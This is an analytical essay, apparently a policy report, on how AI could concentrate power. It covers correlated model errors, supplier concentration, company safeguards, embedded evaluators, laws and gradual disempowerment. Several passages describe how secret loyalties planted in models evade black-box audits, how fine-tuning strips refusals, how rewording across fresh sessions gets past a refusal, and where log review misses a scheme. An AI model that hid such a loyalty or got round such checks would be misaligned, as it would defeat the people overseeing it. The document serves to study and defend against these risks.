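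Writers show a similar pattern. Studies reviewed in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but also more like one another.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the question on a much larger scale. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

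On Helm, each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The average pair did so 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had more options, the average pair agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance.

On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to two models' agreement, and sharing an underlying architecture added about 8. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for a shared developer, architecture and size. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated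 link between them, so a hospital that chose these two for variety would have had almost none, and no documented reason to suspect the overlap.

These percentages cannot be used directly in the table of checkers. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, whereas the table requires how often both fail on the same case. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the percentages. If two models both give the right answer and the key is wrong, they are counted as making the same error, and such cases would make up a larger share of a better model's recorded errors. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and their successors are more alike if the link between accuracy and similarity has held.

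The same researchers showed that shared errors make checking less reliable. They used models to grade other models' answers, as many companies now do to save the cost of human graders. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models from the grader's own developer. If a hospital tests its letter-drafting product with a checker from the same family, the checker may therefore miss errors that both models make and give the product too high a score.

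Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models from five developers to rate real CVs against real job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, an applicant would have a 0.3 per cent chance of getting no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If all the firms had used one model and the same job description, 75 per cent would have got none, however many firms there were.

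Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and competent recruiters would have rejected them too. The 20 per cent therefore overstates the harm from shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg, who argue that a monoculture can benefit applicants on average, since firms still fill about the same number of jobs and people with several offers can choose among them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out altogether. It finds that a single algorithm may make it harder for people to work towards a better result, but may also make the system too easy to game.

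Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 why firms may choose the same algorithm even when everyone would be better off if they did not. Each firm sensibly picks the most accurate option. But the firms then make the same errors, so as a group they can do worse than they would have with less accurate but independent judgements, and no firm sees this in its own test results.

Who controls a model is a separate question from whether it is accurate. If 20 employers rank applicants with models from 20 independent developers, the models may share a bias, but nobody can change all the rankings at once. If they all use one developer's model, that developer can decide with a single update who gets interviews at all 20. In many cases, employers can use different models without losing much quality. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research on "model multiplicity", which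 found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that give different results for particular people. A buyer who wanted independent checkers could test for these differences before signing a contract.

### Why suppliers may stay few

Developing a leading model costs about the same whether ten million people use it or a billion. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and training. With a billion users, that comes to $10 per user, plus the cost of running the model for each of them. A new company that spent the same amount on an equally good model but had only ten million users would need to cover $1,000 per user plus running costs, so it would have to charge far more or lose money for years.

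These costs have risen quickly. The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026 for research and serving customers, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Few companies can raise this much money, and those that can are often cloud companies or partner with one.

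A large supplier can also learn more from how its tools are used. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that centralised learning from many users has strong advantages over learning from each user separately. Suppose one drug order in 100,000 involves a rare and dangerous interaction. A hospital that places 20,000 orders a year would see it about once in five years. A supplier to 500 such hospitals would see it about 100 times a year and could correct its model for all of them. That would save lives but also make the hospitals reluctant to switch to a smaller supplier. The advantage presumably shrinks once a supplier has seen enough cases, and it exists only if contracts let the supplier learn from customers' data.

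Developers also buy the firms that build products. SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular coding tool that had let programmers choose among several developers' models. DevOps.com reported in December 2026 that SpaceX had renamed it Grok Build, after its own Grok models. The new owner could keep offering rivals' models, make Grok the default or drop the others. Before the sale, Cursor was an independent customer that could move a lot of business from one developer to another. A purchase like this may not change any developer's market share on the day it happens, so the HHI for models would stay the same even though one fewer independent company now chooses among models.

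### Evidence that customers can leave

Suppliers have so far found it hard to keep their market share. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI's share of business use fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025. Haranas reports that Amazon's share of the cloud market fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic are about equally good, and open-weight models are only months behind, so a customer loses little quality by switching developers.

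Prices have fallen fast as well. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Work that cost $900 would cost between $1 and $100 a year later. A company that cannot afford to compete for the best model could therefore sell last year's level of ability cheaply, which is enough for many hospital letters.

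Some businesses are taking advantage of cheaper and more specialised AI models. Using payment data from the corporate card company Ramp, Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, expects these models to threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth from business customers. Total spending is still rising. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports a 1.65 per cent increase in October, and Menlo Ventures' report *2026* estimates the year's business spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's. Such fast growth leaves room for new suppliers, but cheap models spread control only if companies other than the current leaders sell them.

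Newcomers could also rent computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably held less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But it expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity to keep growing faster than the world's in 2026, and the top developers may hold a much larger share within a few years.

Many large companies already buy from more than one developer. In the a16z survey, 78 per cent used OpenAI's models in their regular operations and 44 per cent used Anthropic's, so at least 22 per cent used both (78 + 44 − 100). In a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, around 85 per cent had adopted OpenAI and around 55 per cent had adopted Anthropic, which implies that at least 40 per cent had adopted both.

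A company with two AI suppliers may still have neither ready to replace the other. a16z found that the leading developer varies with the task, so a company might use Claude to write code and GPT to answer customers. If either developer withdrew its model, the company would lose that service until its staff had moved the work to the other model and tested it. Windsurf could keep serving programmers in June 2025 because the alternatives were already running in its product.

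## Checks inside AI companies

A developer can change fourteen hospital products in an afternoon, but it needs its employees to do so. An engineer writes the update, a colleague reviews it and a manager decides when to release it. If one person could do all of this alone, that person would have the developer's full power over the hospital and every other customer.

### Who can direct the strongest models

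Several groups inside a developer can direct its models. Training staff choose the data and the behaviour to reward. Researchers routinely fine-tune models (train a finished model a little further) in their experiments. Security staff decide who may copy or run the strongest versions, and executives can give orders to everyone else. Forethought points out that executives may already have the permissions needed to misuse a model, or could demand them.

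An executive who wants a secretly loyal model today needs engineers to build it, and any of them could refuse or warn someone. AI systems that can do the engineers' work would remove that obstacle, as they do for Dr Reeves in Forethought's story, and each generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next. Developers therefore need to set up checks while they still employ people who can object if those checks are removed.

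Forethought expects these checks to help even though a determined chief executive might later remove many of them, because some people would seize power only if it were easy. Removing an established safeguard would also inconvenience other powerful people, who could resist or at least ask why.

### Measures for developers

Forethought recommends that developers list uses of their AI that are forbidden to everyone, including their own executives. The rules would go into the company's contracts and its model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and that developers use in training it. They could require the AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade the company's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Such rules would forbid the AI from helping an executive hack a ministry, and employees could cite them when refusing an order. They would do less to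 stop people from concentrating power through lobbying or legal loopholes. Strict rules also slow down legitimate work, so an executive could plausibly justify relaxing them.

Logs can reveal misuse that looks innocent in a single conversation. A request to find weaknesses in a power company's software could come from someone repairing it or someone planning to attack it. Reviewers who can see a month of requests, and know the person's job, have a better chance of telling which. If they read a random share q of all sessions and a scheme takes n sessions, the chance that they read at least one of them is

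1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Reviewers who read 1 per cent of sessions would have an 87 per cent chance of seeing part of a scheme that took 200 sessions, but only a 1 per cent chance of seeing one that took a single session. They would also have to recognise what they saw as part of a scheme. Reviewing logs therefore works best against schemes that take many sessions and offers little protection when one answer is enough, as it might be with a military system.

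Logging can fail for ordinary business reasons too. Courts can demand a company's logs as evidence, so the company's lawyers may prefer to keep few. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, government customers often require suppliers to retain no data at all. The developer then has no records to review.

Developers also make versions of their models without the usual refusals, mainly to test what the models could do if misused. Forethought describes a hypothetical leader who first considers a coup when such a model's output presents seizing power as the best way to achieve his aims, along with a plan that lets him deny everything. A company could avoid making these models, or make one for a particular test and delete it afterwards. It could also require two people to approve each use. But anyone who can fine-tune the ordinary model may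 be able to remove its refusals, so these restrictions work only if the company also controls fine-tuning.

Giving several teams access to a company's best AI prevents a small group from having much better AI than everyone around it. Forethought proposes sharing the strongest research models with auditors and employees from different teams, so that nobody could create a hidden loyalty too sophisticated for the others to find. It also proposes having one team write the model spec, another turn it into training data and a third train the model. This would make it much harder for someone on only one team to insert a loyalty, but two colleagues could still conspire, and all three teams might report to the same executive.

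*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) gives a stricter condition, which comes from research on how rulers divide their armies to prevent coups. Dividing control of computing helps only if no single coalition can disable every way of recovering it. Suppose a company has three ways to stop an executive who misuses its model:

- The security chief and an engineer can revoke her access.
- The board's chair and the company's lawyer can suspend her.
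- The cloud provider can shut down the computers once the company's lawyer confirms that the request is genuine.

The executive needs only two allies, the lawyer and the security chief, to defeat all three protections, because the protections are not fully independent. If an outside law firm confirmed the request to the cloud provider, she would need a third ally. Mathematicians call the smallest group that can block every route a minimum hitting set, and a company could calculate its own from a list of who must approve what.

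Forethought wants auditors looking for secret loyalties to see a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced both. It cites a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams with access to the training data found an objective hidden in a model, while a team that could only question the model did not. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) similarly found that auditors who could only test a model from outside missed a planted loyalty unless someone told them whom it served. A check of the training data picked out the suspicious examples. These were small models with loyalties planted by researchers, and a company's own AI might hide one more skilfully.

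An audit also can't catch changes made after it. Developers can detect them by computing a short code, or digital fingerprint, from all the model's parameters and storing it in several places. If a code computed later doesn't match, someone has altered the model. Forethought also proposes having a team of insiders try to obtain an unrestricted model and plant in it a hidden loyalty to themselves. If they succeeded, they would expose gaps that testing each safeguard separately could miss.

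All of these measures apply both to one general system and to a fleet of products, but not equally well.

| Measure | One general system | A fleet of products |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | The rules must cover every kind of work | Each product can have short, exact rules |
| Logs | One log can contain a whole scheme | Reviewers must combine the logs of many products |
| No unrestricted models | The company has one model to guard | Every team that can fine-tune the base model could make an unrestricted copy |
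| Several teams | The company must divide the work deliberately | Product teams divide some of the work already, but one team may still control the base model |
| Audits | One audit covers every identical copy | Auditors must check the base model and any training added for each product |

### Rules written into the models

The leading developers have already written rules about power into their models' instructions. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. This is one of a few rules that no instruction can override, even one from Anthropic. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by fair methods or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether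 the person is acting openly.

OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to undermine people's autonomy and participation in civic life. It also bars models from adopting their own goals, including gaining power. But the Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above everyone else's instructions and is less explicit than Anthropic's constitution about what a model should do if the threat comes from the company itself.

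*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, even when their users order them to. It calls an agent that obeys its user and ignores the law an "AI henchman". The paper argues that following the law matters most for agents that exercise government power. Existing law has an advantage over a company's model spec as a standard, because legislatures and courts made it in public, whereas a company can edit its spec whenever it likes.

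But an agent may have to interpret an unclear law while two officials give it contradictory accounts of the facts. A ruling party that controls the legislature can also change the law before giving the order. Anthropic's questions about fairness and accountability could cover that case, but they leave the model far more room for judgement, and people disagree about which uses of power are legitimate.

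Rules in a base model reach every product built on it, unless the product's maker trains them away. But a narrow product may lack the information it needs to apply them. Suppose a government plans to detain protesters in a hospital. The bed forecaster gets a request to empty two wards, the letter-drafting product gets a batch of early discharges, and the rota product gets a request for guards. Each request looks routine. One general system handling all three would have a better chance of recognising the plan and refusing. Dividing work among tools can therefore make the AI less likely to refuse, even though it makes human refusal more likely if different people run the tools.

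### Whether an AI can refuse as a soldier can

Anthropic bases its rule on the leverage that soldiers and officials have always had over rulers by being able to refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces those people, the company wants Claude's refusal to provide some of the same check.

People's refusals are partly independent. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 clerks, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). One hundred copies of a model will mostly make the same decision, so if there is a 5 per cent chance that training has taught the model to refuse such an order, there is a 95 per cent chance that every copy obeys. Good training could make this uniformity an advantage. Groups of clerks have rarely refused unanimously, but if a model reliably refused illegal orders, all 100 copies would refuse.

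A clerk would also remember an order from the day before. Someone whose request is refused by an AI can open a new session, which has no memory of the refusal, and reword the request until a copy complies. Only the logs would show how many attempts it took.

The most serious objection to relying on refusals is that whoever trains a model can train it to stop refusing. People have repeatedly done this to open-weight models with modest fine-tuning. A refusal is therefore a good safeguard against customers, officials and most employees, who can use the model but not change it, but a much weaker one against a chief executive, who can order a new version.

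A corrupt executive who wanted to retrain an AI to remove its safeguards would need computing power, access to the model's parameters and someone to do the training. Separate teams could withhold each of these, which might slow her down. Under Forethought's rules, the AI would also refuse to help remove its own safeguards. Anthropic lets Claude decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but Claude should not sabotage or evade a legitimate attempt to correct or retrain it. Anthropic chose this because training may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing, and people would then need to be able to fix them. Making an AI impossible to retrain would protect it from a corrupt executive, but it would also prevent an honest one from correcting it.

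A soldier who refuses an order can also tell a newspaper, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both told their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. One reason is that a model can easily mistake a novelist's plot or a safety test for a real conspiracy. Forethought proposes a narrower form of reporting, in which developers would configure AI to alert independent people if someone asked it for help with a coup. Those people would have to investigate many false alarms, but an executive could no longer assume that the AI's refusal would stay private.

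### Outside evaluators

Someone outside the company has to confirm that these rules, logs and audits exist and work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access similar to its own staff's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Six people from METR began work at Anthropic the following month. They have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic also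 works with the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR staff read five passages that the public could not see and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

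That review shows why private access is valuable, since a reader of the public report alone would have thought the monitoring better than METR did. Private access also revealed more about how much AI speeds up research, which matters for any runaway lead. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

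The public still has to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

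OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, the company announced four assessors, each with a defined subject, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this (six people for four months) |
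| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and a test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception (six weeks) |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication and to remove confidential information. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do not let OpenAI remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions limit its conclusions. But it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined.

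The rule on conversations would matter a great deal in a case of secret loyalty, because the first sign might well be an engineer mentioning that an executive asked for something odd. Apollo would then need confirmation from OpenAI, or evidence from systems that the same executive might control.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agreed. The scope was in dispute within three weeks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke of Apollo said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

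Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects to comparing METR to a bank supervisor, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

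The assessments that OpenAI announced all concern what its models might do against the company's wishes. None covers who at OpenAI can direct the models, or whether one person could do so alone. METR's broader role at Anthropic includes checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, so it could cover these questions if Anthropic made a commitment about them. An evaluator could check a company's controls on who can direct its models in a few weeks, by asking for the strongest model's access list and trying to get a change through with only one person's approval.

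Embedded evaluators work well for a single system because six people can concentrate on one model, and their findings apply to every copy. With many AI tools, they can examine the base model but probably not hundreds of products, many of which belong to other companies.

### The White House accord and duties in law

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document lists four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws.

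Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord gives no public authority the right to see the auditors' reports or to punish a company that ignores them. The reports go to an independent committee, which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said is each company's own board. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so an auditor who found him misusing the company's AI would be reporting it to directors he can replace.

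Laws in California, New York and the European Union create duties that companies cannot cancel.

| | Who receives reports | Maximum penalty | Protection for staff who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's board | None | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's emergency services office | $1 million per violation | Yes, for staff who work on serious safety risks |
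| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | An office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | General state employment law |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, under the EU's whistleblower directive |

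The American fines are tiny for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. The reports matter more, because officials learn about incidents from them while there is still time to act. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally, because exclusive access would begin with internal use. The EU's duties mostly apply to models that companies put on the market. However, the AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, a power that neither American state has in the same form.

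None of these laws is aimed at an executive who seizes power. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model that escapes its developer's control. If a model followed its chief executive's instructions and helped take over the company's rivals and then the government, this might fall outside the definition until someone died. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring developers to report who can change or run their strongest models without anyone else's involvement. The current duties can apply to a single system or to a base model behind many products, but they fall on the model's developer. A firm that builds a letter-drafting product on that model usually has far fewer duties.

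In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026) calls this plan "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A federal law would cover every American developer. If it also replaced the state laws, an administration friendly to one company could stop enforcing the rules nationwide.

Employees may notice misuse before any regulator or evaluator does. Görgen describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff warned managers about inadequate monitoring of new models during tests, months before the attack on Hugging Face. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. California's law protects staff who take such a warning to the state if they reasonably believe the danger is serious, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.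 This protection works the same way whether a company runs one system or many products. It depends on employees who understand what they see, so it will weaken as AI takes over their work.

### Boards and owners

A board that can dismiss the chief executive has authority over everything the company owns, whether one system or a hundred products. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. There is no publicly known case of the trust overruling Dario Amodei, the chief executive, so its strength is untested.

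In 2025, OpenAI planned to remove its commercial business from the control of its non-profit parent, but it left the non-profit in control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could have taken the company to court, which gave them power over its executives that no evaluator has.

The earlier test was in November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had clear legal authority to do this, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The staff prevailed because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI had been doing their jobs, the company could have ignored their threat, and it could also ignore staff who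 wanted a chief executive removed.

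## Checks on governments that use AI

OpenAI's staff could overrule their board because the company could not run without them. Governments depend on many more people in the same way. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out, and that he had not done it. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 members voted to end martial law.

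Refusals like this don't always work. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, and the Chinese government found other officers who would. Forethought argues that AI could remove even this unreliable check. If AI systems loyal to the ruler did the work of soldiers, civil servants and everyone else he needs, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing. The ruler could also replace the people who helped him take power and might otherwise turn against him later.

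### How tools reduce the number of people a ruler needs

A ruler can escape much of this dependence without a fully automated army. Suppose a government has 10,000 police officers and needs all of them to clear the capital's streets, but only 1,000 would obey an order to fire on a crowd. It then buys drones, camera software and a dispatch system that let one officer do the work of fifty. Now it needs only 200 officers, a fifth of those willing to fire. These products are still tools, because an officer approves every use of force, but the government no longer needs the officers who would refuse.

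The remaining 200 people gain some leverage, since each now does a much larger share of the work. But the government can choose them for loyalty, pay them well and watch them closely, which it could hardly do with 10,000.

With AI, surveillance needs even fewer people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180. Suppose a city's million residents each send 20 messages a day. If reading a message takes ten seconds, the police would need about 6,900 people working eight-hour shifts to read them all. A language model could sort the same messages for signs of dissent. If each message contains 100 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) and a cheap model costs 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost $200 a day. A model can do this bounded task without having aims of its own.

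### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a society could lose these checks without a coup, a plot or a sudden jump in what AI can do. The title refers to people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their work in all three.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people influence large institutions. Some influence is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest exists because institutions need people's work. Companies make things people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay has stayed at about 60 per cent for more than a century. They think the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever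 seen a society without it.

They apply the argument to three things a state needs.

| What the state needs | How this gives people influence | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Productive citizens pay more tax, so the state has reason to educate them and keep their cooperation | Most revenue could come from the profits of AI companies |
| Police and soldiers | They can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the population they come from risks a revolt | The state could need far fewer of them and could stop protests before they grow |
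| Officials, lawyers and judges | They use their own judgement when they apply a rule | AI could draft and interpret laws that few people understand |

Even if nobody intends it, a government could find after ten years of buying AI tools that it can manage without most of the people who might once have refused an order. The tax office might buy software that finds evasion, then the welfare office a product that assesses claims, and later the interior ministry one that predicts where crowds will gather. Each purchase saves money or improves a service. Ministers also worry that rival countries will pull ahead if they automate faster, and software, unlike senior officials, does not build a power base of its own. Since this can happen even when every product works as its buyer intended, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough.

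In the milder scenario, people are prosperous, crime is low and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the worse scenario, the state no longer needs its citizens and stops providing for them, and they struggle to meet even basic needs.

A small group could also end up in charge behind elections that look normal. Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described such a scenario in an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In it, people are getting rich and vote for whichever candidate offers the most generous benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. This is much closer to the definition of extreme concentration than Kulveit and colleagues' milder outcome, in which perhaps nobody is directing events.

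### Whether people would let it happen

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice they are losing influence, they may not be able to stop it by voting, because pressures in one part of society spread to others. Institutions can corrupt one another by the same means they use to check one another. A government might try to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

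*Gradual Disempowerment* also relies on an analogy with states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they do not need their taxes. Norway is a counterexample, as it was an established democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Pensioners are another, since they do little paid work but vote in large numbers and receive a great deal of public money. Strong institutions can evidently protect people whose labour the state does not need. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police, courts and army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, so neither case shows what happens when a state needs almost nobody.

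*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people have the most leverage early on, when governments and companies still need them. A general strike or a lost election could slow automation long before police forces could operate without people.

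AI may also help citizens directly. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but has also made it far harder for autocrats to hide corruption. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. Both benefits depend on someone being able to act on the information. For example, if a newspaper proves that a president stole an election, judges still have to rule against him and police have to enforce the ruling.

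Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with history and economic reasoning. They do not measure how far the process has gone, though some of it could be measured. If they are right, workers' share of national income should fall, and so should the share of government revenue that comes from taxing them. A steady fall in both would be a warning that citizens were losing leverage, even if elections still looked healthy. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

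### An estimate of 23 per cent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post in Forethought's newsletter by a writer using the name nonplus, tries to estimate the risk of deliberate power concentration. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk at about 11.5 per cent, plus whatever risk they see if either assumption fails.

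Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. nonplus considers these less likely because a company's own government could notice its growing power and intervene.

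The estimates combine the writer's intuition with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive estimates, but of smaller questions. Breaking a question down can expose inconsistencies, but it cannot replace missing evidence. Nobody has ever controlled the future, so there are no past cases to check the estimates against. Small changes in judgement can also change the result a lot. Suppose a route requires four obstacles to fail, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing. The route then has a 6 per cent chance of succeeding (0.5⁴). If each chance is 60 per cent, the route succeeds 13 per cent of the time, and if each is 40 per cent, less than 3 per cent. The post gives wide ranges for its estimates, and a reader could reasonably arrive at a total several times higher or lower.

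The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, because people can examine the reasons for it. If Cotra is right that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming, a government might notice too late, and the 8 per cent given to companies would be too low. The route in which a president and a company work together deserves particular attention, because the government usually enforces the laws that restrain companies. Such an alliance might also extend its power beyond one country. Forethought suggested in 2025 that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country led in AI.

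Guarding against one of the two largest routes can also raise the risk from the other. A democracy that adds checks to its military AI makes a coup at home harder, but if the checks slow it down, an autocracy is more likely to overtake it. Safeguards that cause little delay are therefore much easier to justify.

### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose an army needs 1,000 combat robots, and each supplier has a one-in-ten chance of having hidden a loyalty to its own chief executive in the software. If the army buys every robot from one supplier, it has a 10 per cent chance of a wholly disloyal force. If it buys 200 from each of five independent suppliers, plotters could control a majority of the robots only if at least three suppliers were disloyal and worked together. The chance that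 three or more are disloyal is less than 1 per cent.

If an army buys robots from five suppliers instead of one, and each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises from 10 per cent to 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). Buying from several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal robots can stop the disloyal ones. The army would need to station the fleets so that no single fleet guards the capital, and give them separate communications so that one supplier could not disable the others. It would also need to ask which base model each supplier uses, since five fleets built on the same model would give it almost no protection.

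The calculation concerns a supplier that betrays the government. It is little reassurance if the danger is a president who openly tells all five suppliers to make their robots obey him. He would need only the suppliers that agreed, and could give them the contracts of those that refused.

### Military AI that obeys the law

An army could train its AI to refuse clearly illegal orders and to accept others only through the proper chain of command. Requiring the chain of command stops a president from bypassing the generals and directing the machines himself, but it is not enough by itself because he can replace the generals with more obliging ones. Refusing illegal orders is not enough either if the president's own lawyers decide what the law means, or if emergency powers make almost anything legal.

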